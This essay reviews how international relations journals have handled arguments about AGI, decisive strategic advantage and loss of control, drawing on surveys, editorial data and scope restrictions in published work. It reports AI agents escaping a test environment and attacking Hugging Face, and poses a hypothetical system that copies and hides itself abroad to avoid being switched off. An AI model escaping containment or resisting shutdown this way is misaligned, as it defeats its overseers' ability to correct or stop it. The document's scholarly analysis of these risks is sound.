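# How international relations journals have received arguments about AGI and superintelligence

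## The claims, the journals and the dispute

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and other actors across borders, including war, alliances and institutions. In recent years, some IR scholars have asked how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the likelihood and conduct of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that their work deals overwhelmingly with narrow AI. Narrow AI, such as a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images, functions only within particular domains. Another literature, much of it written by philosophers, computer scientists and employees of AI companies, concerns systems that would equal or surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking. Its authors make three claims about world politics. For years, the leading IR journals published almost nothing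 about such systems.

### Three claims about AI and world politics

One claim is that AI may transform economies and armies within decades or sooner. If software could do the work of a weapons engineer, a government could run thousands of copies day and night, and a missile that now takes fifteen years to develop might take two. In 2023 researchers asked 2,778 AI experts when machines would outperform people on nearly all tasks, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of that point. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, add that forecasts have quickly moved to earlier dates since. Sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, reply that even the best design must still go through procurement and production, which slow the process.

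A bolder claim is that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, may gain a decisive strategic advantage. This means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep that position. The usual route is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to write better AI software and to design and manufacture better chips, and the improved systems then do this work better, so progress speeds up. An initial lead of a few months might then become enormous. For example, two nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could strike back with missiles hidden in submarines or on mobile launchers. If one of them had a system that could find all of those missiles, or design a defence that stopped them all, it could threaten the other without fear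 of retaliation.

The remaining claim is that humans may lose control of such systems, meaning that the systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a ministry might assign an advanced system to defend its networks. Because the system cannot defend them once its operators switch it off, it might copy itself to computers abroad and hide the copies, even though nobody designed it to resist. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, says that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe".

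A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others, for example by expecting AI to remake industry but doubting that any single state will capture most of the gains. The claims about decisive advantage and loss of control even conflict, since a government that cannot control its system has no advantage to use. IR scholars describe the world of states as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn this anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but that a superintelligent system that escaped control might take the top place instead.

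Most later authors start from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, cite it as an overview of the subject, and also on the speed of an intelligence explosion and the chance that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. The concern is older than the book. I. J. Good thought that a machine of superhuman intelligence would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

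### What AGI means

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists four current ones: AI that reaches human-level intelligence, AI that exceeds human cognition in all areas, AI that handles the economically relevant kinds of cognition, and a new form of superintelligent life. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. MIRI says the leading AI companies aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do.

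Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI and means AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

These differences in definition account for some of the disagreement about dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two computer scientists, argued in a 2023 magazine article that AGI had already arrived. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, but he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and he grants that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. The definition also matters to the claim of decisive advantage. A system that does office work as well as a good employee would raise output, perhaps greatly, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to find hidden submarines. An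 author who argues that such a system would lead to world dominance must also defend some further step, such as an intelligence explosion or a very large number of copies.

### AI in late 2026

Governments now have practical reasons to consider these questions. Anthropic says that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026, according to *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI. In early September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. That autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating incidents that included the hacking of an Australian government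 website. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. None of this establishes that AGI exists or that anyone has lost control of it. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

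### The outlets, their readers and their rewards

Arguments about AGI and world politics can appear in several kinds of outlet. Editors of refereed journals ask other specialists to judge a manuscript before they accept it. The core IR journals are the refereed journals that IR scholars rank highest. Many other refereed journals cover IR, philosophy, futures studies or public policy. Policy magazines such as *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* print shorter pieces for officials and the interested public, without sending them to referees. Think tanks publish their own reports. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before any journal has accepted it, sometimes without ever submitting it to one.

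The best evidence on how scholars rank the journals comes from the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary, which has surveyed IR faculty since 2004, most recently in 2022 (TRIP, *Faculty Surveys*). For the 2017 survey, the project identified 4,849 IR scholars in the United States, of whom 1,541 answered at least one question. TRIP (2017) asked them to pick the four journals whose articles most influence how IR scholars think. The table shows some of their answers.

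| Outlet | Kind | Share placing it in their top four, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| *International Organization* | Refereed, IR | 60% |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | Refereed, IR | 47% |
| *International Security* | Refereed, IR | 40% |
| *Foreign Affairs* | Policy magazine | 31% |
| *American Political Science Review* | Refereed, all of political science | 24% |
| *World Politics* | Refereed, IR and comparative politics | 23% |
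| *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | Refereed, IR | 22% |
| *Foreign Policy* | Policy magazine | 14% |
| *European Journal of International Relations* | Refereed, IR | 13% |
| *International Affairs* | Refereed, IR | 5% |

*US Dominance in International Relations and Security Scholarship in Leading Journals* treats *International Organization*, *International Studies Quarterly*, *International Security* and *World Politics* as the field's four major journals, and the survey supports that choice. It is less clear which other journals belong with them. In *Can IR Have Its Own Big 3 Journals* (2020), Krista Wiegand, then co-editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, compared reputation with citation counts. Her own journal ranked second by reputation but only twenty-second among IR journals in a widely used citation ranking, yet it received 725 manuscripts in 2019. *International Affairs*,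 a British journal that few American respondents named, came fourth in the same citation ranking. A paper published there might therefore count as a success in a British department but need explaining in an American one.

Wiegand writes that IR scholars seeking tenure, which makes an academic post permanent, often have to explain to colleagues in other subfields why certain IR journals are good. Some departments even require an article in one of the three leading general journals of political science.

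Writing for other outlets counts for much less toward tenure. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney 2018) used a 2014 TRIP survey with 1,620 respondents in the United States. The survey set the value of an article in a top refereed journal at 100 and asked how much other publications counted in tenure decisions at the respondent's own institution. A policy report scored slightly more than 50 and a newspaper or magazine piece slightly more than 25. Respondents thought that both should count for more, about 75 and over 33 respectively. These figures reflect scholars' beliefs about what their institutions reward, and votes in real tenure cases may differ, as the three researchers concede, but junior scholars choose where to submit based on such beliefs. Faculty at professional schools of international affairs reported that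 their institutions gave more weight to policy writing than political science departments did. The survey did not ask about preprints.

Officials have nearly the opposite preferences. TRIP (2018) surveyed 625 people who had worked on trade, security or development policy in the US executive branch under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. Of these, 19 per cent called scholarly journal articles very important to their work, compared with 36 per cent for policy journal articles, 42 per cent for think-tank reports and 63 per cent for newspapers and magazines. More than half said lack of time was a very significant obstacle to their colleagues' use of academic work, and 45 per cent said the same of its abstractness. Maliniak and colleagues report that explicit policy recommendations appeared in fewer than 9 per cent of 7,792 refereed articles, compared with 41 per cent of 1,477 articles in *Foreign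 Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*.

Scholars therefore write for the core journals mainly to reach one another and to secure a career. Only policy magazines strongly influence both audiences, since almost a third of the IR faculty in the 2017 survey put *Foreign Affairs* in their top four. Preprints are fast, and AI researchers use them routinely. The preprint that Rendall and colleagues posted in October 2026 cites a newspaper report of 14 September.

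In 2017, 65 per cent of TRIP's respondents named Oxford University Press, Bostrom's publisher, among the four presses they thought most influenced the field. Only Cambridge was named more often. An IR scholar who wanted to take up Bostrom's argument could therefore cite a book from a press that colleagues respected, whatever they thought of the argument.

### The dispute

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote that he had seen "almost nobody in my field" ask how a threat to the whole species affects the structure of global politics. His post, *We're all going to die?*, appeared on 17 September 2026, nine days after Coxon's resignation. Lindsay argues that the excitement about AGI is itself grounds for suspicion, because the companies and defence contractors who spread it stand to profit.

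Gunitsky was giving an impression and had not counted articles. His complaint is specifically about extinction, so it would not by itself show that the field had ignored military advantage. Both men made their cases outside refereed journals, Gunitsky in his own newsletter and Lindsay in an essay on the website of Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

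## How an IR journal selects a manuscript, and what an absence can show

Gunitsky's impression that almost nobody in IR asks about extinction has at least two possible explanations. Journals may have rejected papers about AGI, or scholars may never have written or submitted them. The published volumes would look the same either way, so telling the explanations apart requires knowing how a manuscript reaches print and where it can fail.

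### Choosing a journal

The editors of *International Organization* will not evaluate a paper that another publisher is reviewing, according to the journal's *Guidelines for Contributors* (2017). They also consider a manuscript insufficiently original if as much as half of its ideas or evidence has appeared elsewhere. A scholar who first publishes an argument about AGI as a think-tank report may therefore be unable to submit it to the journal later.

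The career rewards for refereed articles attract only authors who expect to be published. Suppose a junior scholar believes that a paper on AGI has a 2 per cent chance at a core journal and that a short version has a 20 per cent chance at a magazine. On the tenure scale of Maliniak and colleagues, a top article earns 100 points and a magazine piece about 25. The expected credit is therefore 2 points from the journal and about 5 from the magazine, and the magazine piece takes much less work. The scholar will probably write for the magazine or choose another topic. Even if the journal's editors would have judged the paper like any other, they never receive it, so the scholar never learns that the estimate was wrong.

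A quick rejection takes little of an author's time. In their *Mid-Year Report to the Executive Council of the Midwest Political Science Association* (Berinsky and Reiter 2025), the editors of the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS), a leading general journal of the discipline, give an average wait of four days for papers that never went to referees. Writing the paper takes longer. From 4 November 2026, AJPS will also limit each author to three submissions in twelve months, with a waiver for a fourth once a year, so a risky paper will use up one of the few submissions an author has. That rule may discourage risky papers in future, but it can't explain an absence that came before it.

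### The editor's first reading

An editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without consulting referees, which academics call a desk rejection. At the *American Political Science Review* (2025), at least two members of the editorial team read every manuscript first. The current editors, who took over in June 2024, desk-reject more papers than their predecessors did, so that referees spend less time on papers with little chance of acceptance. They compare an outside referee, who has not seen the year's other submissions, to a food critic who has to rank a city's restaurants after eating at one.

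A journal could reject a paper on AGI because it fits the journal's aims poorly. The 2017 guidelines of *International Organization* exclude any study that does not emphasise an international phenomenon as a major cause or effect. That would rule out a paper on how a company might keep control of its own system, but not one on whether rivals would start a preventive war against a country close to building AGI, attacking now because they expect to be weaker later. Many texts on AGI propose solutions to a current world problem. The editors say they may publish such proposals, but prefer work that also applies theoretical ideas or addresses general questions in the field.

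Still, nothing in the stated aims bars the subject. In July 2026 the website of *International Organization* invited articles that propose generalisable theories, improve social scientific knowledge "and/or offer new empirical insights", so a purely theoretical paper would qualify. The 2017 guidelines also let an author submit a ten-page proposal for a review essay on recent developments, to be assessed by two referees, which suits a new literature. *International Studies Quarterly* has a further reason to be open. Daniel Nexon, its lead editor from 2014 to 2018, explains in *Reflections on Journal Editing* (2019) that the journal belongs to a scholarly association, the International Studies Association, and so has a duty to represent its members' different methods, theories and subjects.

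Journals can reject a manuscript for its form as well as its subject. The editors of one IR journal write in its 2025 *Activity Report* that most of their desk rejections were of papers outside the field. They also turned away papers that lacked a theoretical framework or a basic question, and papers written as opinion pieces or reports. An AI researcher submitting a policy paper on superintelligence could be rejected on any of these grounds, whatever the editor thought of superintelligence. Rules about form can exclude nearly all submissions in a category. In June 2025, AJPS began to accept short research notes, which had to concern methodology or use meta-analysis. Its editors received eleven and sent only one to referees, because the other ten did neither.

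Journals differ greatly in the share of manuscripts they reject without sending them to referees. The *AJPS editorial report April 2025* gives a desk-rejection rate of 70 per cent for the *American Political Science Review*, well above the rate at AJPS. At the Central European Journal of International and Security Studies (CEJISS), a smaller IR journal, the rate in 2024 was 84 per cent according to its *Citation metrics*, and three quarters of the papers that went to referees were published. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers*, a simulation study of editors and referees, contains comparable figures for 2014. The table also includes general political science journals because their editors publish the fullest records.

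| Journal and period | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Organization*, 2017 guidelines | not given | about 30% | about 5% | International Organization |
| *International Studies Quarterly*, 2014 | not given | 46.2% | 8.9% | *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers* |
| *International Studies Quarterly*, final year of Nexon's team | over 650 | not given | 10–12% | *Reflections on Journal Editing* |
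| *American Political Science Review*, 2024 | 1,711 | 70% (AJPS editors' figure, year not given) | not given | American Political Science Review; American Journal of Political Science |
| AJPS, 2024 | 1,317 | 49% | 7% | American Journal of Political Science |
| AJPS, January to early September 2025 | 921 | 54% | 9% | Berinsky and Reiter |
| CEJISS, 2024 | not given | 84% | 9% | CEJISS |

The AJPS rate of 9 per cent in 2025 is slightly high because the outgoing editors had pressed authors to return their revisions before the handover. Berinsky and Reiter put the normal rate at 7 per cent.

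In 2014 AJPS editors desk-rejected only 20.7 per cent of papers, less than half the share at *International Studies Quarterly*, although the two journals accepted almost the same share. By 2025 the desk-rejection rate at AJPS had also passed 50 per cent. When editors reject most papers themselves, the fate of a paper on an unfamiliar topic depends mainly on whether a few people with broad responsibilities think it is worth a referee's time. Specialist referees have more influence when editors send most papers out for review.

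### Referees and their reports

If the editors keep the paper, they have to find reviewers. The editors of the *American Political Science Review* say this is difficult for specialised and technical submissions, and that only slightly more than half of the previous team's invitations succeeded. The AJPS editors sent about 2,400 invitations between January and early September 2025, or roughly six for every new manuscript that went out for review, though some of the invitations were probably for revised papers. Neyazi reports that editors in political communication, a neighbouring field, described the same shortage of reviewers at a 2026 workshop.

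Referees are harder to find for a paper on AGI. Suppose an author argues that an intelligence explosion would let one state find another's nuclear submarines. The editor needs someone who can judge whether AI systems could speed up AI research that much, and someone who knows how navies hide submarines. Few IR scholars know the technical literature, and a computer scientist may not know what IR scholars have already written about deterrence. A referee who knows only half the subject may find the other half unconvincing, or judge the paper by standards of evidence that no argument about a future technology could meet.

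The referees then send the editor reports with a recommendation. In the first eight months of 2025, AJPS referees recommended rejection in 47 per cent of cases, revision in 30 per cent, publication with minor changes in 10 per cent and publication as it stood in 14 per cent. The editors require at least two reports to reject a paper and three to invite a revision. If three referees decided independently, all three would recommend something other than rejection about 15 per cent of the time (0.53³). The editors invited revisions for about a fifth of the new papers they sent out. The comparison is rough, since the recommendations may include those on revised papers and referees of a good paper tend to agree, but it suggests that one hostile report often greatly reduces a paper's chances.

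At the *American Political Science Review*, the editors make the final decision with input from outside referees, so an editor could overrule a referee who dismissed AGI as science fiction. They usually rely on only two outside reports, with a third in difficult cases, so the editor has to decide when an enthusiast and a sceptic disagree.

### Revision and the final decision

Journals accept almost no paper without revision. AJPS editors accepted none of the 881 new manuscripts on which they reached a first decision in this period, and invited revisions for 9 per cent. They accepted 78 per cent of the first revisions they received and invited a second revision for another 15 per cent. They also accepted most second revisions, so an invitation to revise leads to publication roughly nine times in ten.

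Revision could still remove AGI from a paper that is accepted. A referee who likes an article on AI and deterrence but distrusts its pages on superintelligence may ask the author to cut them, and an author close to acceptance has a strong reason to agree. The journal would then publish an article on narrow AI, and readers could not tell from it that an earlier draft discussed superintelligence.

### What zero publications can show

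Suppose that a journal accepts 6 per cent of manuscripts, a rate between those of *International Organization* and AJPS, and that its editors treat papers on AGI exactly like all others. Each paper then has a 0.94 probability of rejection. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that ten papers are all rejected is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. For fifty papers, it is about 5 per cent. For *n* papers and an acceptance rate of *p*, it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three acceptance rates, the last of which is the middle of the range that Nexon gives for *International Studies Quarterly*.

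| Papers submitted | 5% accepted | 6% accepted | 11% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 54% | 31% |
| 25 | 28% | 21% | 5% |
| 50 | 8% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

These are the probabilities of an absence if the editors are fair, not the probabilities that the editors are fair given an absence. To judge the editors' fairness from an absence, one has to compare fair treatment with some alternative. If biased editors would accept only 1 per cent of papers on AGI, ten such papers would all fail with probability 90 per cent, compared with 54 per cent under fair treatment, so an absence is only about 1.7 times as likely under bias. With fifty papers, the probabilities are 61 and 5 per cent, and an absence is about thirteen times as likely under bias. If nobody submitted anything, an absence is certain in both cases and is no evidence of how editors would have behaved.

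So an absence is strong evidence of bias only if many authors submitted papers on the subject, and nobody outside the journals knows how many did. It is quite possible that only five did. By the end of Nexon's term, *International Studies Quarterly* alone received more than 650 manuscripts a year. At that rate it would receive more than 6,500 in a decade, and even fifty papers would be less than 1 per cent of those.

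The calculation assumes that papers on AGI are of ordinary quality for the journal. If most came from authors who did not know the IR literature, a fair editor might accept far fewer than 6 per cent. If established scholars took the risk only with their best work, the fair rate would be higher and an absence more suspicious. Outcomes may also depend on one another. If one author sent the same weak paper to four journals and all rejected it, the last three rejections would add little evidence to the first. The *American Political Science Review* lets rejected authors transfer their referees' reports to any of 30 participating journals, if the referees agree. When only a few people are competent to judge a subject, the same sceptic may referee several papers on it, so fifty rejections could reflect one person's opinion.

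Every editorial office has a list of the manuscripts it received, so the missing number could be found. Yoder and Bramlett (2011), in *What Happens at the Journal Office Stays at the Journal Office*, surveyed political science journals and found them reluctant to collect and release such data. In *Talking academic journals collecting data* (2013), Nexon, then about to take over *International Studies Quarterly*, complained that IR scholars rarely study their own peer review. Editors have since published more data, but mostly totals by subfield, method and the gender or race of authors. Berinsky and Reiter report, for instance, that IR made up 18 per cent of AJPS submissions in 2025, or about 166 papers, up from 13 per cent in the report of October 2024. These totals don't show how many of the papers concerned AI, let alone AGI.

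Past editors of the *American Political Science Review* compared each subfield's share of submissions with its share of acceptances over a decade and found that the two roughly moved together for IR and the other large subfields. This suggests that what a journal prints depends heavily on what authors submit. But it is weak evidence about AGI, because editors could reject every paper on AGI, accept a few more on trade or civil war, and leave IR's share of acceptances unchanged.

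Editors could settle much of this themselves. In *Gender in the International Studies Quarterly Review Process*, Nedal and Nexon examined how that journal handled manuscripts because women published in it at a lower rate than the number of active female researchers would suggest. An editor could similarly search old submissions for "superintelligence" and publish only the counts, by year and outcome, without naming any author. Editors of the *American Political Science Review* traced manuscripts they had rejected to see whether AJPS or the *Journal of Politics* later published them. The same method could show whether rejected papers on AGI were published elsewhere. The current editors plan to let referees publish their reports, but only alongside accepted articles, so reports on rejected papers will stay private.

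### What authors and editors have said

No author seems to have said publicly that a core IR journal rejected a paper on AGI, and no editor seems to have described rejecting one or advising an author not to submit one. Political scientists who moved into AI governance, such as Allan Dafoe, who had earlier published research on war, could say whether they tried the core journals first, but none appears to have done so publicly. Nexon's essays on editing discuss peer review in general, and he warns that his observations come from one journal during one period.

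Passing remarks by IR scholars suggest inattention to AGI more than repeated rejection of papers about it. In *The Future of International Relations Theory*, Daniel Drezner, who teaches at the Fletcher School, describes a seminar session on whether the world has changed too much for existing theories. The readings covered the environment, globalisation and crises that feed one another. AI came up as a tool that might help scholars build theories of a complex world, not as a further cause of change. This was one class at one school, and Drezner was not writing about journals.

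Gunitsky's remark comes closest to a statement about the discipline. If he is right, probably few people wrote papers about extinction, so editors had few to reject. But he can report only what he has seen. A colleague who wrote such a paper and abandoned it after two discouraging referee reports would have looked to him like someone who had never considered the question.

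## What the journals published on AI up to 2022, and how AGI was left out of scope

Journals keep their submission records private, but anyone can read the articles they published, and some authors explain in them why they leave AGI aside. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), found a lot of popular writing on AI but little systematic academic work on what it meant for national security. Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in *Survival*, called the strategic-studies literature on AI "sparse". Six years later, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, in *AI IR* (2024), described the literature on AI and international relations as "thriving yet still fragmented". Since IR scholars did take up AI during these years, the absence of AGI needs a separate explanation.

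### Bode's review of the field

Ingvild Bode, director of the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, reviewed this literature in *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), published in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Bode writes that IR scholars first took an interest in AI in the early 2000s, mainly because of autonomous weapons. Their interest grew steadily in the 2010s and surged in the 2020s.

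Bode groups the literature under four themes: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. Scholars of the balance of power ask whether a state that leads in AI will upset it, and whether China and the United States are in an arms race. Some specialists in military innovation doubt that AI is so revolutionary. Scholars of governance ask how states and international organisations could regulate AI, and what happens when they don't. Others study disinformation, such as Russian campaigns and fabricated videos of politicians, or ethical questions, including which military tasks people may hand to a machine. Bode also describes three newer lines of research, in which scholars treat technology as a product of society, criticise the idea of an AI arms race, or study technology companies and the Global South alongside the great powers.

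AGI is not among the four themes or the three newer lines, although the headings could have covered it. An article on decisive strategic advantage would belong under the balance of power, and one on loss of control under governance or ethics. Bode's definition of AI would not have excluded AGI either. She borrows a loose definition from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which describes AI roughly as an attempt to build machines that can do more than people programmed them to do.

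The review is less useful for judging how many articles there were. Bode gives her own reading of the field and does not describe a database search, search terms or a rule for including articles. Her notes cite only two articles from the four journals usually treated as the field's leaders. One is Robert Jervis's 1978 *World Politics* article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. The other is an *International Security* article on drones. She leaves out the 2018 articles by Horowitz and Payne and an article on AI in the winter 2021/22 issue of *International Security*, so she could have left out an article on AGI as well. But a specialist would probably have noticed a large body of work on AGI, and she mentions none, which suggests that IR had little or no such work.

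A keyword search would overcount articles on AGI. For example, it would return Horowitz's article, which contains the words "artificial general intelligence" and cites Bostrom, although Horowitz mentions AGI to exclude it. An accurate count would require reading each result to separate articles that analyse AGI from those that mention it only briefly.

### AGI as too distant

A scope restriction is a statement that an article deals with existing or narrow AI and leaves AGI aside. Horowitz's is unusually explicit. He places AI systems on a continuum from AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go and can do nothing else, to a superintelligent AGI that could think for itself and solve a broad class of problems. He reports Bostrom's warning that such an AGI might take over the world and even eliminate humans as an unintended result of its programming. Between AlphaGo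 and superintelligent AGI he places "transformative AI", which can go beyond a single task but falls short of superintelligence. He then confines the article to the narrow end of the continuum.

He gives two reasons. The first is that narrow applications are the most likely to affect armed forces, and with them the balance of power, over the next two decades. The second is that experts disagree about whether AGI that could outpace people will appear in the short to medium term or is still hundreds of years away. To illustrate this uncertainty, he cites surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a system capable of writing a best-selling book by 2049.

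The point about likelihood supports the restriction better than the point about disagreement does. If experts can't agree whether AGI is near, nobody can rule out that it is. But an unlikely development may matter more than a likely one. Suppose an analyst gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years and thinks it would shift the balance of power ten times as much as narrow AI. AGI then contributes 1 unit to the expected shift (0.1 × 10), and the 90 per cent chance of having only narrow AI contributes 0.9. A sceptic would reject the factor of ten, but settling that dispute requires studying AGI's effects.

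The argument that AGI is too distant to consider also weakens as time passes or forecasts change. Horowitz's two decades end in 2038. Half of the researchers Horowitz cites expected a machine-written best-seller by 2049, while the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite gave a date of 2047 for nearly all tasks. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but by 2023 experts expected a harder achievement sooner.

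Payne, who works on strategy and psychology at King's College London, also sets AGI aside as distant. He calls the AI of 2018 "narrow and brittle", good in its own area but poor at shifting to new tasks, and agrees with sceptics that earlier bursts of enthusiasm for AI ended in disappointment. He sees "no credible, imminent prospect" of a malign machine like those in the films *The Terminator* and *2001*, because current systems faithfully maximise whatever reward their designers set.

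Yet in the same passage, Payne comes close to the argument about loss of control. He compares a military AI to an agent acting for a principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. The agent may produce results that the principal did not foresee, either because the principal gave poor instructions or because the agent developed goals of its own while trying to carry them out. Writers who worry about superintelligence describe the danger similarly, but Payne applies the comparison to systems that armed forces were likely to acquire soon, whose unexpected actions would happen on a battlefield.

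The article makes bold claims about narrow AI. Payne suggests that AI may be part of only the second great revolution in strategy, because it would move strategic decisions beyond purely biological minds. He dates the first, the growth of human cognition, to some 100,000 years ago. He also imagines swarms of underwater robots that detect tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. Navies could place them at bottlenecks in the ocean, making it harder to hide the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. Readers of *Survival* could therefore find part of the argument about decisive advantage without any mention of superintelligence.

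The same restriction appears in books. In *Review* (2023), Amelia Arsenault assesses *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala. She reports that they call general AI hypothetical and conclude that, because the systems in use are narrow, nobody need fear superintelligent machines replacing states in the near future. Arsenault approves, since exaggerated fears could mislead policymakers. But she criticises the book for not asking whether non-human agents could eventually challenge realism, the school of IR that treats states as the main actors in world politics. She also cites an earlier book chapter by Ryan Kiggins, who argued that autonomous systems oblige IR to reconsider what counts as an international actor. Her praise and criticism are in tension, because restricting the discussion to narrow AI makes it easy to skip the question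 she faults the book for not asking.

Existing systems were also a weaker basis for inferring the near future than they had been in 2018. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft a speech, translate it and write computer code. Horowitz had described narrow AI as designed for one specific task "with no prospect of doing anything beyond that task". ChatGPT did not fit this description, but few people thought it was AGI, so scholars who divided AI into narrow systems and a hypothetical general one had no good place for it. It would have fit Horowitz's middle category.

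### AGI as unsuited to the method

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory shows why an author might think that AGI is near and still decide that the discipline's tools can't deal with it. The theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. The British navy, for instance, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield. To apply the theory to AGI, a researcher would need to know the price of the equipment, whether it comes from commercial or military suppliers, and whose status inside the organisation it threatens.

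Horowitz notes that most research on technology and world politics concerns mature technologies or completed military innovations. In 2018 no armed force had used AI in a way he would count as a military innovation, so he had to adapt the theory even for narrow AI. He does not give this as a reason for leaving out AGI, but the difficulty is greater for AGI because nobody knows what it would cost to run or which officers would resist it. The theory also assumes people decide how to use a new technology. A system as capable as a good staff officer might plan much of the military's reorganisation itself, and the theory itself would then need revising.

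*Prediction and Judgment* (Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, 2022), the *International Security* article that Bode leaves out, has a similar limit. It starts from the observation that commercial machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper. This raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that people need to use predictions. For example, a program may estimate that an object in a photograph is probably a missile launcher, but a commander must still decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the houses nearby. Data and judgement may be scarce in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armed forces that rely more on AI will face much uncertainty and organisational friction, and that the human part of war will become more important.

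The conclusion depends on a division of labour in which machines predict and people judge. AGI in the usual sense would do both. To extend the argument to AGI, one would have to show that machines can't acquire the judgement that war requires, or that governments would refuse to rely on machines' judgement. Neither claim follows from the economics of prediction. That limit is reasonable in an article about machine learning that armies can already buy, but citing the article as a general answer to claims about AGI would stretch its argument.

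Goldfarb and Lindsay had already written about judgement for a policy audience in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. There they called human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. Publishing a policy paper on a subject evidently did not prevent them from later publishing an article on it in a core journal, at least when they could offer a theory taken from economics.

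### AGI as impossible

Neither Horowitz nor Payne excludes AGI on the grounds that it is impossible, a reason that would hold however forecasts changed. Lindsay later dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive by 2041, which comes closer to calling it impossible but is still a claim about timing.

The closest example is *The Unspoken Assumption*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine that questions whether anyone can replicate biological intelligence. The assumption that someone can is relevant beyond AGI, because it can also mislead people who write about narrow AI. The article argues that this matters to strategists because the assumption shapes what they expect of AI in the medium and long term. But questioning the assumption doesn't refute it, and a planner who thought replication merely doubtful would still have to allow for it.

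IR scholars probably have a practical reason to argue that AGI is distant rather than impossible. An author who calls it impossible must defend a claim in computer science or the philosophy of mind, which few IR referees could judge, whereas one who calls it distant can cite a survey of experts. Sometimes the wording expresses doubt about the concept itself, as when *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), in the journal that had published Horowitz, refers to worries about "so-called artificial general intelligence".

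### The exception of 2016

One refereed strategy journal had already published an article that considered general AI, Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne's "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2016). It argued that AI would very soon have a profound effect on how states conduct strategy and would disrupt existing balances of power. Payne, a political psychologist, wrote the *Survival* article two years later. Ayoub was training in medicine at Oxford and doing research in AI, so together they knew the strategic literature and some of the technical literature.

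Ayoub and Payne began with the psychology of strategy, asking how AI would affect the decisions of leaders, who are prone to misplaced optimism and to groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts. They then examined the military potential of narrow AI, which they called "modular" because such a system works well only in the environment it was built for. They ended with general AI, which they described as a more distant prospect. Their notes cite the philosopher John Searle, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and an essay by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI.

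Ayoub and Payne thus agreed with later authors that general AI was further off than narrow AI, but they discussed it anyway. The order of the article may have helped them with referees, since most of what they said about psychology and current systems would stand even if a referee thought general AI would never arrive. The psychological question also applies to both kinds of AI, since either might lack the fears and loyalties that affect human leaders. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* is a specialist journal, not one of the four leading journals, so the article doesn't show that *International Organization*, for example, would have accepted it.

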